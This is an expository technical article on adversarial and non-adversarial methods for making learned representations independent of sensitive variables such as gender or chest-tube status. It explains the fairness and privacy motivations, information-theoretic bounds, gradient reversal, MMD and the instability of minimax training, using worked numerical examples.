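# Adversarial and non-adversarial methods for making learned representations independent of a sensitive variable

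## What does it mean for a representation to be independent of a sensitive variable?

A representation is the list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes from raw data and uses in place of that data. An encoder, usually a neural network, maps an input X, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, to a representation Z. A second, usually simpler model then uses Z to predict a task label Y, such as whether the applicant will repay or whether the patient has a collapsed lung. Often Z also contains information about an attribute that the task does not require, such as the applicant's gender or a treatment the patient has had. This attribute is the sensitive variable, S. Researchers have developed many methods for training encoders so that Z contains as little information as possible about S and still supports good predictions of Y.

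Deleting S from the data is not enough to make a representation independent of it, because other columns carry the same information. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ZIP codes, which correlate with ethnicity in the United States. Lenders who practised redlining discriminated by neighbourhood, so they did not need a column for race. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls such substitutes "redundant encodings". Some are obvious, such as the column in Adult, a census dataset used in much of this research, that records whether a person is a husband or a wife. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), Parikh, Petersen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on Adult without S, and new classifiers could still predict group membership from Z with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing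 and 1 is perfect. Large-scale pretraining does not solve the problem by itself. In experiments in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the representations from nanoTabPFN, a small pretrained network for tables, kept most of the information about S that the raw columns held.

### The data-release setting

An organisation that controls every step up to the final decision can constrain the decision directly, and Cerrato and colleagues think that simpler, better-understood methods are then preferable. The case for making Z independent of S depends on different parties handling different steps. A trusted party with access to S trains the encoder and releases only Z, and other people, whom the trusted party may not know, train their own models on Z. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) gives the example of a credit bureau that prepares the data, a bank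 that decides on loans and a government authority that oversees both. The bureau does not need to know Y, since the bank may hold the repayment records.

The trusted party cannot assume that vendors will try to be fair. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an indifferent vendor, who cares about accurate predictions but not fairness, from an adversarial vendor, who sets out to discriminate. A representation that protects against the adversarial vendor also protects against the indifferent one, who will not be more unfair by accident than a competent adversary is on purpose. Researchers therefore look for a property of Z that holds for every model anyone might train on it, which is a much stronger requirement than fairness from one known classifier.

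Hospitals now face a version of the same problem. Some share embeddings (representations from a large pretrained model) instead of images, because embeddings take less storage and less compute to train on. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies chest X-ray embeddings that a custodian releases for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The sensitive variable S is whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of invasive treatment. The attacker could be a participating hospital that knows S for its own patients, trains a classifier on their embeddings and applies it to those of other hospitals' patients.

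That example concerns privacy more than fairness, but the mathematics is largely the same, and *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) uses one method for both. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) removed text from photographs of faces, with S recording whether an image contained any. In pooled medical data, S may be the hospital or the scanner, and the aim is to stop a model from learning the characteristics of a particular machine instead of signs of disease.

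### Definitions

A representation Z is independent of a sensitive variable S when Z has the same distribution in every group defined by S: p(z | s) = p(z) for all z and s. Someone who sees Z then learns nothing about S.

Mutual information measures how far a representation is from that ideal. Write H(S) for the entropy of S, the uncertainty about it in bits; for a two-valued S that equals 1 with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which comes to one bit for an even split. Write H(S | Z) for the average uncertainty that remains after seeing Z. Then

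I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S | Z),

which is zero exactly when Z and S are independent.

Some methods aim for a weaker property called guardedness, which means that no predictor in a given class, usually the linear predictors, can recover S from Z better than a constant guess. For linear predictors and the usual convex losses, this holds exactly when Z has the same mean in both groups, as He and colleagues recall. A guarded Z can still reveal S completely. Suppose Z is always 0 in one group and is +1 or −1 with equal probability in the other. Both means are 0, so Z guards S against linear predictors, but Z² reveals S with certainty.

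The remaining definitions concern the decisions people make from Z. A classifier with output Ŷ satisfies demographic parity when it gives positive decisions at the same rate in both groups, and the demographic parity gap is the difference between the rates:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)|.

If Z is independent of S, every classifier that sees only Z has a gap of zero. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) derives this from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that no computation on Z can add information about S that Z lacks.

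Parity is a debatable goal when the groups differ in Y. In the part of Adult that McNamara and colleagues used for training, 30.8% of men and 11.1% of women earned more than $50,000, so a perfect predictor of income would have a parity gap of almost 0.2, and forcing the gap to zero must reduce accuracy. The usual alternative, equalised odds, requires equal rates of positive decisions among people with the same true label, so both groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The corresponding property of Z is independence from S within each label class, p(z | s, y) = p(z | y), as Parikh and colleagues set out. Neither kind of independence implies the other. Reducing I(Z;S) favours demographic parity but not necessarily equalised odds, a limit that *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* states for its own method.

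When data is released, what counts as a disclosure depends on whether the embedding Z is required to be independent of the sensitive variable overall or within label classes. Chest tubes are much more common among patients with a collapsed lung, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can already guess whether a patient has one without seeing Z. According to He and colleagues, the data custodian should worry instead about what Z adds among patients with the same diagnosis. Independence also depends on the population as well as the encoder. Parikh and colleagues show that if a disease becomes more common in one group and nothing else changes, independence within label classes still holds, but overall independence generally does not.

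### A worked example

Suppose half the population has S = 1 and half has S = 0, and Z is a single bit that equals 1 with probability 0.7 when S = 1 and 0.3 when S = 0.

An adversary, meaning any classifier that tries to predict S from Z, does best here by guessing that S equals Z, which is right 70% of the time. A bank that ignores S and approves everyone with Z = 1 would approve 70% of one group and 30% of the other. That is a parity gap of 0.4, and no rule based on Z alone has a larger one. Before seeing Z, the uncertainty about S is 1 bit. Afterwards the odds are 70 to 30 one way or the other, which leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information I(Z;S) is about 0.119 bits.

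The 70% and the 0.4 are the same fact in different units. Score an adversary h by its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates in the two groups:

BA(h) = ½ [P(h = 1 | S = 1) + P(h = 0 | S = 0)].

Since P(h = 0 | S = 0) = 1 − P(h = 1 | S = 0), rearranging gives

P(h = 1 | S = 1) − P(h = 1 | S = 0) = 2 BA(h) − 1.

If h's output is read as a loan decision instead of a guess about S, the left-hand side is h's parity gap. (If the difference is negative, flipping every answer makes it positive.) Any downstream classifier can serve as an adversary and vice versa, so the largest parity gap of any downstream classifier is twice the best adversary's balanced accuracy, minus one. In the example, this is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. McNamara and colleagues prove this result, and Madras and colleagues add a counterpart for equalised odds, in which the adversary receives both Y and Z. The largest parity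 gap also equals the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z, which *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) states in terms of the adversary's error.

Balanced accuracy matters because groups are seldom equal in size. Men make up 67.1% of McNamara and colleagues' training data from Adult, so an adversary that always predicts "male" is 67.1% accurate even though it has learned nothing from the representation. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5, so the formula correctly gives a gap of zero.

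Mutual information also limits the gap. When the two groups are the same size, a second theorem of McNamara and colleagues bounds the gap by 1 − 2q, where q is the error rate below one half whose entropy equals H(S | Z). In the example, q is 0.3 and the bound is again 0.4. Even very small mutual information can allow a noticeable gap. If the two probabilities are changed to 0.55 and 0.45, I(Z;S) falls to only about 0.007 bits, but a bank can still approve one group ten percentage points more often than the other.

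### Searching for the worst case

All of this concerns the best possible adversary, which guesses whichever group makes the observed z more probable. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) point out in *FARE* that nobody can compute those probabilities for a neural-network encoder. Any classifier trained in practice gives only a lower bound on the leakage, the information about S that an adversary could still extract. McNamara and colleagues note that this gives anyone who wants a representation to look fair a reason to test it with a weak learner.

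Most methods measure dependence as the greatest difference between the groups that any function in some class can detect in Z, and train the encoder to make that difference small. They differ in how they find this difference. Adversarial methods search for it with a second neural network, trained alongside the encoder to predict S. Edwards and Storkey describe this network as an adaptive measure of dependence. Kernel methods use a class of smooth functions for which a formula gives the greatest difference directly. The best known kernel measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the distributions of Z in the two groups. A third approach avoids the search by training the encoder to minimise an upper bound on I(Z;S).

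The approaches are more similar than their names suggest. Kairouz and colleagues show that an encoder trained against the best possible adversary minimises I(Z;S), the quantity the bounds address, when the adversary is scored by ordinary log-loss. The differences are therefore mostly computational, concerning which approximation is accurate and which one trains reliably. Edwards and Storkey wrote in 2015 that it was not yet clear when to prefer MMD to an adversary.

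In this literature, "adversarial" does not refer to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a trained classifier.

### The recurring datasets and the first method

A few datasets recur in the experiments. Adult holds census records of about 45,000 people, with an income above $50,000 as Y and gender as S. German credit describes 1,000 bank customers by 20 attributes, with good or bad credit as Y and, usually, age as S. Bias in Bios contains short online biographies, with the person's occupation as Y and gender as S. Dial consists of tweets, typically with sentiment as Y, and S records whether the language is closer to African-American or Standard American English. The tweets come from the corpus introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that dialect in this corpus was inferred from where people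 tweeted. S in Dial is therefore an estimate, and predicting it perfectly would not mean knowing anyone's dialect perfectly, let alone their race.

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel et al., 2013) proposed the first method of this kind, which used no adversary. Its encoder places a small set of prototypes, or typical points, in the input space and gives each person a probability of belonging to each prototype, with higher probabilities for nearer ones. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the error in reconstructing X from the prototypes, the error in predicting Y, and the absolute difference between the two groups' average membership probabilities, summed over all prototypes. When the third term is zero, any classifier that is linear in the probabilities gives both groups the same average score.

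On Adult, the largest difference for any prototype was 0.0027, and Zemel and colleagues concluded that Z retained essentially no information about S. They also reused the representation to predict age, a new task, and lost less than 7% in accuracy while removing more than 97% of the bias. Their conclusion about S was too strong, because equal averages give only the linear guardedness defined above, and a vendor who receives each person's full set of probabilities can train a nonlinear model on it. A decade later, Cerrato and colleagues did this with software that automatically searches over many kinds of model, and they predicted S well above chance at many settings of the method.

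## How does training against an adversary remove the information?

Zemel and colleagues' method equalised averages between groups, which left nonlinear traces of S in Z. A neural network can detect such traces, so later methods train one to predict S from Z and adjust the encoder until the predictions fail. Schmidhuber first described this principle in a 1991 technical report. His 1992 paper, *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, used it to make a network's output units statistically independent of one another, rather than of a sensitive variable. Each unit had a predictor, a small network that learned to predict the unit's value from all the other units, while the unit's own weights changed to make the prediction worse. Predictors with hidden layers worked better than linear ones. If one unit is always the exclusive-or of two others, a linear predictor cannot detect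 the relationship, so training creates no pressure to remove it.

### Edwards and Storkey's four networks

Edwards and Storkey applied the idea to a sensitive variable. Their model has four networks:

- The encoder computes Z from X.
- The decoder reconstructs X from Z. Its cost, C, is the mean squared error.
- The predictor estimates from Z the probability that Y = 1. Its cost, E, is the log-loss.
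- The training adversary estimates from Z the probability a(Z) that S = 1. Its score, D, is the average of S log a(Z) + (1 − S) log(1 − a(Z)).

D is the adversary's log-loss with the sign reversed, so it is never positive, and it rises towards zero as the adversary's predictions improve. The joint loss is a weighted sum,

L = αC + βD + γE.

Write φ for the adversary's parameters and θ for those of the other three networks. Training is then the minimax problem

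min over θ, max over φ, of L(θ, φ).

Only D depends on φ, so for the adversary this is ordinary classifier training. The encoder affects all three terms. With D alone, the encoder could output the same Z for everyone, which would reveal nothing about S but would be useless. The other two terms prevent this. Users can set α to zero if they care about only one task, or γ to zero if they have no particular task. Since only E involves Y, data from people whose label is unknown can still be used for the other two terms.

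Ideally the adversary would reach its optimum after every change to the encoder. Edwards and Storkey consider that unrealistic and alternate single steps instead, with step size η:

1. Draw a random batch of examples, compute L, and update the adversary: φ ← φ + η ∇φ L.
2. Draw another batch, compute L again, and update the other networks: θ ← θ − η ∇θ L.
3. Repeat.

(The pseudocode in their paper interchanges θ and φ on the left of the two updates and uses α for the step size as well as for the reconstruction weight.)

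In the second step the adversary's weights stay fixed, and the gradient passes back through them to the encoder. Suppose the adversary's estimate that S = 1 rises with the first coordinate of Z. The update then lowers that coordinate for people with S = 1 and raises it for people with S = 0, so the two groups move closer together. In the next steps the adversary learns to use another difference between the groups, and the encoder reduces that one too. A solution of the minimax problem is a fixed point of this process, but there is no proof that the process converges, and in practice the balance between the networks is unstable.

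### The bound on discrimination

Why should a classifier's failure to predict S make decisions about Y fairer? Edwards and Storkey answer with the H-divergence, a distance between two distributions that depends on a class H of yes-or-no classifiers. For the two groups' distributions of Z it is

d_H = 2 max over h in H of |P(h(Z) = 1 | S = 1) − P(h(Z) = 1 | S = 0)|.

They show that the predictor's demographic parity gap is at most ½ d_H. The predictor is itself a member of H, so its gap cannot exceed the largest gap in H. In the earlier example, where Z is one bit with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, d_H is 0.8, so the bound is 0.4.

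The bound covers only decision rules in H. A bank that trains a more flexible model than any in H could produce a larger gap. The bound also holds only for the people in the sample. Extending it to the whole population adds a term that shrinks as the sample grows but increases with the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the class is. A richer class therefore protects against more downstream users but requires more data. The adversary in training maximises D rather than the gap itself, so its score only approximates the H-divergence.

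### Results on Adult and Diabetes

Edwards and Storkey compared their method with that of Zemel and colleagues on two datasets, Adult and Diabetes. Their version of Adult had 102 attributes, and they used 35,000 people for training. Diabetes has about 100,000 US hospital records with 235 attributes. In Diabetes, Y is whether the hospital readmitted the patient, and S is whether the patient is Caucasian.

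For each method they trained 100 models with random settings, drawing β between 0 and 50 and γ between 0 and 10 for their own. They then picked the model with the highest value of

accuracy − t × parity gap

on validation data. The number t expresses how much accuracy a user would give up for a smaller gap; at t = 1, a percentage point of one is worth a percentage point of the other. They varied t from 0 to 3 and repeated everything on five random splits of the data.

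The adversarial method scored higher on the test data at every value of t, on both datasets. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero at most values of t on Adult, and up to about t = 2 on Diabetes. On Adult, increasing β relative to γ reduced the gap roughly linearly at first, but further increases had little effect.

This is good evidence for fairer decisions, but weaker evidence that Z had lost its information about S. The scores describe a predictor that was only a logistic regression and was trained together with the encoder. They do not measure how well a post-hoc adversary, a new classifier trained after the encoder is frozen, could recover S.

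The experiment with photographs used the same scheme, except that the adversary inspected the reconstructed image instead of a hidden representation. Training required some photographs with text and others without, but did not require the same photograph in both forms. Such pairs served only to choose the settings and test the result. The reconstructed faces looked plausible, but had flaws that were visible when zoomed in.

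### Gradient reversal

The alternating scheme trains the two sides in separate steps. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), which Edwards and Storkey name as their inspiration, combines these into one step. It addresses domain adaptation, in which a model learns from labelled data of one kind, such as film reviews, and must then work on unlabelled data of another kind, such as book reviews. S records which kind an example belongs to.

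They insert a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. When the network computes its predictions, the layer passes Z on unchanged. When gradients flow back to update the weights, the layer multiplies them by −1. The adversary's weights therefore move to reduce its loss, while the encoder's weights move to increase it, and any standard training software can do both in a single pass. If L_Y is the task loss, L_S the adversary's log-loss and λ the weight on the adversarial term, the encoder's update is

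θ ← θ − η (∂L_Y/∂θ − λ ∂L_S/∂θ).

Suppose the derivative of L_S with respect to some encoder weight is −0.2, so raising the weight would make S easier to predict. Ordinary gradient descent would raise it. The layer turns −0.2 into +0.2, and the encoder lowers the weight instead. An earlier version of the layer, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), multiplies the gradient by −λ, which also sets its strength. No true function behaves like this, because a function that leaves its input unchanged has derivative 1. Ganin and colleagues call the layer a "pseudo-function". Schmidhuber had used the same shortcut in his experiments, computing one gradient for both sides and flipping the sign for one of them.

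Ganin and colleagues illustrate the effect with a network of 15 hidden units that must tell apart two interleaved crescents of 150 points each. The unlabelled data are similar crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while the adversarially trained one classified all of them correctly. They also specify that the adversary's class of functions should include the label predictor's, the same condition that limits the bound on discrimination above.

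### Giving S to the encoder or the decoder

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, describe training as a game with three players: an encoder, a predictor of Y and an adversary. Unusually, their encoder receives S as well as X, which can help it cancel the effects of S. If S is the lighting in a photograph, for example, the encoder can brighten photographs taken in poor light. Similarly, a translation system needs the source language to translate "gift", which means poison in German. The adversary is still necessary because giving S to the encoder does not by itself keep S out of Z.

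With q for the probabilities that the networks output, the game is

min over encoder and predictor, max over adversary, of the average of λ log q(S | Z) − log q(Y | Z).

Assuming networks of unlimited capacity, Xie and colleagues prove that, for any fixed encoder, the best adversary outputs the true probabilities p(s | z) and the best predictor outputs p(y | z). With these substituted, the encoder's objective is to minimise H(Y | Z) − λ H(S | Z), which means making Y as certain as possible given Z, and S as uncertain as possible. If S has nothing to do with the task, as with lighting and a person's identity, both terms can reach their best values at once and the value of λ does not matter. If S and Y are related, as gender and income are in the Adult dataset, the two terms conflict and λ sets the trade-off between them.

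Their experiments used gradient reversal. They report 74.4% accuracy for Y on German credit and 84.4% on Adult, compared with 72.3% and 82.3% for the method of Zemel and colleagues. A logistic regression predicted S from Z hardly better than always guessing the larger group. This test was lenient because the classifier was linear, while the training adversary was a three-layer network. Later comparisons using other classifiers were less favourable. The paper says S is age in the Adult dataset, but Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* that the data preparation it follows specifies gender.

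On photographs of 38 people under five lighting conditions, accuracy at predicting the lighting fell from 96% with the raw images to 57% with Z, while accuracy at identifying the person rose from 78% to 89%. Removing S can therefore improve performance when S is only a nuisance variable. But Z still contained considerable information about the lighting, since guessing would be right only 20% of the time if the five conditions were equally common.

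The decoder can also receive S. In Edwards and Storkey's model it receives only Z, so if X depends on S, the reconstruction term rewards the encoder for keeping information that the adversarial term penalises. A conditional decoder removes this conflict by reconstructing X from both Z and S. Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018), in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, tested this on images of handwritten digits, with the digit as S, so that Z should describe only the handwriting style. They used variational autoencoders, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over Z for each input. With an ordinary decoder and no adversarial training, a classifier identified the digit from Z 97.1% of the time. A conditional decoder alone reduced this to 84.1%, and giving S to the encoder as well reduced it to 75.1%. Adding adversarial training brought accuracy close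 to the 10% expected from guessing and barely reduced how well the model described the images, but adversarial training with an ordinary decoder quickly degraded the model.

### Matching the adversary's loss to a fairness criterion

Madras and colleagues argue that log-loss is the wrong score for an adversary whose purpose is fairness, and they replace it with one that equals the fairness measure. For demographic parity, an adversary h scores

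P(h = 0 | S = 0) + P(h = 1 | S = 1) − 1.

By the identity derived earlier, this is h's parity gap. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives Y, and its score is the sum of its success rates in the four groups defined by S and Y, minus 2. Equal opportunity requires only one of the two error rates to match, so the score counts only the two groups with the relevant label, which is Y = 0 in the paper. During training, the networks output numbers between 0 and 1 instead of hard decisions, and the average absolute errors within each group replace the success rates.

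They prove that if the adversary is optimal, no classifier trained on Z can have a gap larger than the adversary's score. For equalised odds, the gap of any classifier g is the difference in its false positive rates plus the difference in its false negative rates. An adversary can repeat g's answer when Y = 1 and give the opposite answer when Y = 0, flipping its answers for a label where the difference has the other sign. This adversary's score equals g's gap exactly, and the optimal adversary must score at least as high.

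The guarantee holds for every downstream task under demographic parity, but under equalised odds it holds only for the label Y that the adversary received, since that criterion refers to a particular Y. The adversary must also receive Z, because an adversary that receives only one classifier's decisions, with or without the true labels, can measure only that classifier's gap. A vendor who trains a different classifier on Z could still discriminate.

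The argument against log-loss uses an example with groups of very unequal size. Suppose Z is one bit and 95% of people have S = 0. Of all people, 92% have Z = 0 and S = 0, 3% have Z = 1 and S = 0, 3% have Z = 0 and S = 1, and 2% have Z = 1 and S = 1. An adversary trained with log-loss puts the probability that S = 1 at about 3% when Z = 0 and 40% when Z = 1. Both are below one half, so it always predicts S = 0, which corresponds to a parity gap of zero. An adversary trained on Madras and colleagues' score predicts that S equals Z, which gives the true gap, 0.92/0.95 + 0.02/0.05 − 1 = 0.37.

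The example is less damaging than it looks because it keeps only the guesses and discards the probabilities, which the encoder's gradient comes from. Since 3% and 40% are very different, the log-loss still reflects about 0.046 bits of information about S and penalises the encoder. The example does show that log-loss gives little weight to a small group, while the parity gap weights both groups equally.

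On Adult, each version of the score tended to give the best trade-off on its own criterion, especially where the gaps were small. The parity version also generally did better than log-loss. The ordering was less consistent elsewhere, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

They also tested what happens when vendors choose new tasks, using the Heritage Health dataset of insurance claims and medical records for over 60,000 patients. S is age, split at 70. They trained an encoder with a conditional decoder and the equalised-odds adversary, froze it, and then trained ordinary classifiers on Z to predict ten kinds of insurance claim, none of which had been used as labels to train the encoder. Their method had the smallest equalised-odds gap of the five methods on seven of the ten tasks, and its gap was on average about 20% smaller than that of a classifier trained directly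 on the data.

Substantial gaps remained, however, the largest of which was 0.44 on a scale that runs to 2. The theorem does not cover these tasks because the adversary never received their labels. The adversary was also not optimal. A separate network could still predict S from Z with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group and 78.7% for a representation trained without a fairness term.

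### Why the adversary's loss measures information

The gap is the natural quantity for fairness in decisions, but log-loss has a more direct justification when the aim is to remove all information about S. Wang and colleagues and Moyer and colleagues both derive this justification. Since I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S | Z), and H(S) depends only on how common each group is, the encoder can reduce the mutual information only by increasing H(S | Z).

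Computing H(S | Z) requires the true probabilities p(s | z), which nobody knows. An adversary supplies estimates q(s | z) instead. Its cross-entropy, which is the same thing as its average log-loss, is

CE(q) = −E[log q(S | Z)] = H(S | Z) + E[KL(p(· | Z) ‖ q(· | Z))].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimates are from the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The cross-entropy is therefore never less than H(S | Z), and an adversary that outputs the true probabilities attains that minimum. It follows that

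I(Z;S) = H(S) − min over q of CE(q) ≥ H(S) − CE(q) for every adversary q.

The adversary is trained to minimise its cross-entropy, CE(q), and the encoder is trained to raise that minimum. With an ideal adversary, this minimises I(Z;S) exactly. With a real adversary, H(S) − CE(q) is a lower bound on the mutual information, and it falls short by the adversary's average KL error.

In the earlier example the groups are equal in size, so H(S) is 1 bit, and S agrees with Z 70% of the time. An adversary that says 0.7 has a cross-entropy of 0.881 bits and reports the true value, 0.119 bits. Now suppose the adversary is underconfident and says 0.6. Its cross-entropy is

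−0.7 log₂ 0.6 − 0.3 log₂ 0.4 = 0.912 bits,

so it reports only about 0.088 bits. The missing 0.031 bits are its KL error. An overconfident adversary that says 0.9 would report −0.103 bits, an impossible value for mutual information. All three adversaries guess S correctly 70% of the time, so accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

The choice of the adversary's loss determines which measure of information the encoder minimises. Kairouz and colleagues study a family of losses that includes log-loss, for which the encoder minimises mutual information, and error counting, for which it minimises the probability that the best possible guess about S is correct. Each loss has its own ideal adversary, and a real adversary falls short of it in the same way.

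### How the encoder can lower the number without removing information

The encoder learns to lower the adversary's estimate of the mutual information between Z and S, which equals the true value minus the adversary's error. It can do this by removing information about S from Z, or by rearranging Z so that the adversary's error grows, which leaves the true mutual information unchanged.

An adversary can miss all of the information, as in the earlier example of a guarded representation, where Z is 0 in one group and +1 or −1 in the other. A logistic regression adversary can do no better than predict 0.5 for everyone, which gives an estimate of zero bits when the true value is one bit. An encoder that produces this representation gets no further training signal from the adversary, however long training continues. A neural network with a hidden layer would easily detect this pattern, but any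 network of limited size will miss some patterns, and even one large enough to represent the right answer may not find it in a few gradient steps.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) measures only the information that predictors in a given class can use. Training against an adversary from one class removes the information that class can use but may leave information that another class can use. On Adult, German credit and Heritage Health, representations from earlier methods resisted the kind of adversary used in training but leaked information to other kinds. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) argues more strongly that adversarial methods minimise a lower bound on the information when they should minimise an upper bound. With a restricted adversary, the lower bound can be arbitrarily far below the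 true value.

Whether the bound is upper or lower matters most to someone who has to guarantee something about downstream users. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) relies on a theorem that I(Z;S) is at least ψ(Δ) for every downstream model, where Δ is the model's parity gap and ψ is an increasing function. An upper bound on the mutual information therefore limits every model's gap, but knowing only that the mutual information is at least 0.088 bits does not limit any of them.

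The same caution applies to published measurements. Wang and colleagues report mutual information approaching zero, but they calculated it from the loss of an adversary trained in parallel with the encoder, so the figure is a lower estimate. Moyer and colleagues suggest that longer training might help by bringing the adversary closer to the ideal one. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) also uses an adversary to estimate a bound on the mutual information, and obtains the true bound only as the adversary approaches its global optimum.

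### MMD or an adversary?

Edwards and Storkey left open when to prefer MMD, the kernel-based distance, to an adversary. MMD is computed from a formula, so it needs no second network and no inner search that might stop too early. But the choice of kernel fixes in advance which differences between groups count most, whereas an adversary can adapt to the differences that remain. Xie and colleagues add that MMD compares only two groups at a time, so five lighting conditions require ten comparisons, and a continuous S has no finite list of groups to compare. An adversary needs only a different output layer to handle either case.

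The Heritage Health experiment provides a little evidence that MMD can miss information that a trained network can find. Madras and colleagues measured the MMD between age groups as 0.000027 for their own representation and 0.000034 for a second one, whose adversary had received only the classifier's decisions and the true labels. A representation trained without any fairness term had an MMD of 0.011, so by this measure the first two were almost equally good. But a new classifier predicted age with 76.1% accuracy from the first and 78.7% from the second, the same accuracy as from the representation with no fairness term. They used a single kernel of fixed width, however, and a better-chosen one might have detected the difference. In the same paper, a little over two years after Edwards and Storkey raised the question, they still listed a careful comparison of the two approaches as an open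 problem.

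## Why is adversarial training unstable, and what steadies it?

Edwards and Storkey had no proof that their alternating updates converge, and later users found that such updates often don't. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) calls the method "hard to get right and often touchy", because training diverges quickly when the settings are badly chosen. The instability has several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another. One cause appears even in a game small enough to work out by hand.

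### A game with two numbers

Suppose Z is a single number, and the encoder controls only d, the difference between the two groups' average values of Z. A linear adversary multiplies Z by a weight w, so its average score differs between the groups by w × d. The adversary adjusts w to increase w × d, and the encoder adjusts d to decrease it. The equilibrium is d = 0 and w = 0.

The slope of the payoff is w with respect to d, and d with respect to w. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

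d ← d − 0.1w and w ← w + 0.1d.

The squares of the new values add up to 1.01(d² + w²), so the distance from the solution, √(d² + w²), grows by a factor of √1.01 at every step. After 100 steps, it is about 1.64 times its starting value. Gradient reversal takes simultaneous steps like these because it computes both gradients in one pass.

The difference between the groups' averages starts at d = 1, and the adversary's weight starts at w = 0. The adversary raises w while the encoder lowers d. After 16 steps d is close to zero, but w has reached about 1.08, so the encoder keeps lowering d until it is negative. The adversary then has to reverse its weight, and the pair (d, w) circles the solution about once every 63 steps, a little further out each time.

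In Edwards and Storkey's scheme, the adversary updates first and the encoder then responds to the new weight. Alternating the steps this way keeps d² + w² + 0.1dw constant, which stops the outward drift. However, d and w keep cycling around the solution for as long as training continues, at a distance that varies between 0.98 and 1.03.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that alternating steps do converge for certain games between two-layer networks, while simultaneous steps can diverge. The theorem requires each player's loss to include its own strongly convex term, one that curves upwards in every direction. The w-times-d game has no such term. The networks' width must also grow as the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the number of inputs. For German credit, with 1,000 customers and 20 attributes, that ratio is 50 million,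 before any constants. Finally, the payoff must multiply the two networks' outputs. An adversary that takes Z as its input fits this form only in special cases, such as a linear adversary with a linear score. The theorem therefore supports alternating the steps, but it gives no guarantee for the networks that people use to remove S.

### The likelihood game and the entropy game

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, trace part of the trouble to the encoder's objective. In Xie and colleagues' game, the encoder lowers the probability q(S | Z) that the adversary gives to the true value of S. Roy and Boddeti call this the likelihood version. In their own version, the encoder makes the adversary's probabilities as even as possible, whatever the true value is. The adversary minimises its log-loss in both. With L_Y for the task loss and α for the weight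 on the adversarial term, the encoder minimises

- L_Y + α E[log q(S | Z)] in the likelihood game,
- L_Y + α E[Σₛ q(s | Z) log q(s | Z)] in the entropy game.

A sensitive variable with three values illustrates the difference between the likelihood and entropy objectives. Suppose a person's true value is the first, and the adversary outputs either (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) or (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). The true value has probability 0.33 in both outputs, so the likelihood objective scores them equally. Their entropies are 1.46 and 1.58 bits, so the entropy objective scores the second output higher, and that output reveals nothing about the true value.

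This argument is weaker than it looks because it considers only one person. An ideal adversary's probabilities match the real frequencies, so its average log-loss over the whole population also reflects the other two values. Both adversarial terms then equal −α H(S | Z), and the two games differ only when the adversary is imperfect, as it always is in practice. Roy and Boddeti also derive that, when S and Y are independent, the best encoder makes the adversary's output uniform. With an ideal adversary, this is true only if the groups are the same size. If 67% of people are men and Z reveals nothing about S, the adversary should give each person a 0.67 probability of being a man, not 0.5.

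The entropy objective does not use the true value of S, so the encoder can learn from people whose S is unknown, or from data whose owner is not allowed to see the sensitive labels. The adversary still needs some examples labelled with S.

Roy and Boddeti compare the two games in a linear example with three weights. Every input X equals 1, and the four examples cover every combination of Y and S. The encoder outputs Z = w₁, the adversary estimates the probability that S = 1 as σ(w₁w₂), and the predictor estimates the probability that Y = 1 as σ(w₁w₃), where σ is the logistic function. They plot the paths of the weights within 0.01 of the origin, which is a stationary point of both games. They report that when w₃ = 0, the weights cycle around the origin in the likelihood game and converge to it in the entropy game.

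The gradients bear out only part of this. Write g = σ(w₁w₂) − ½, set α to 1 and let the steps be very small. In the likelihood game,

rate of change of w₁ = w₂g, and rate of change of w₂ = −w₁g.

The rate of change of w₁² + w₂² is then 2w₁w₂g − 2w₁w₂g = 0, so the path stays at a fixed distance from the origin and can never reach it, as Roy and Boddeti found. Since g has the same sign as w₁w₂, the adversary's weight w₂ always moves towards zero. As w₂ approaches zero, so does g, and both weights come to rest. The path therefore covers less than a quarter of a circle and does not cycle.

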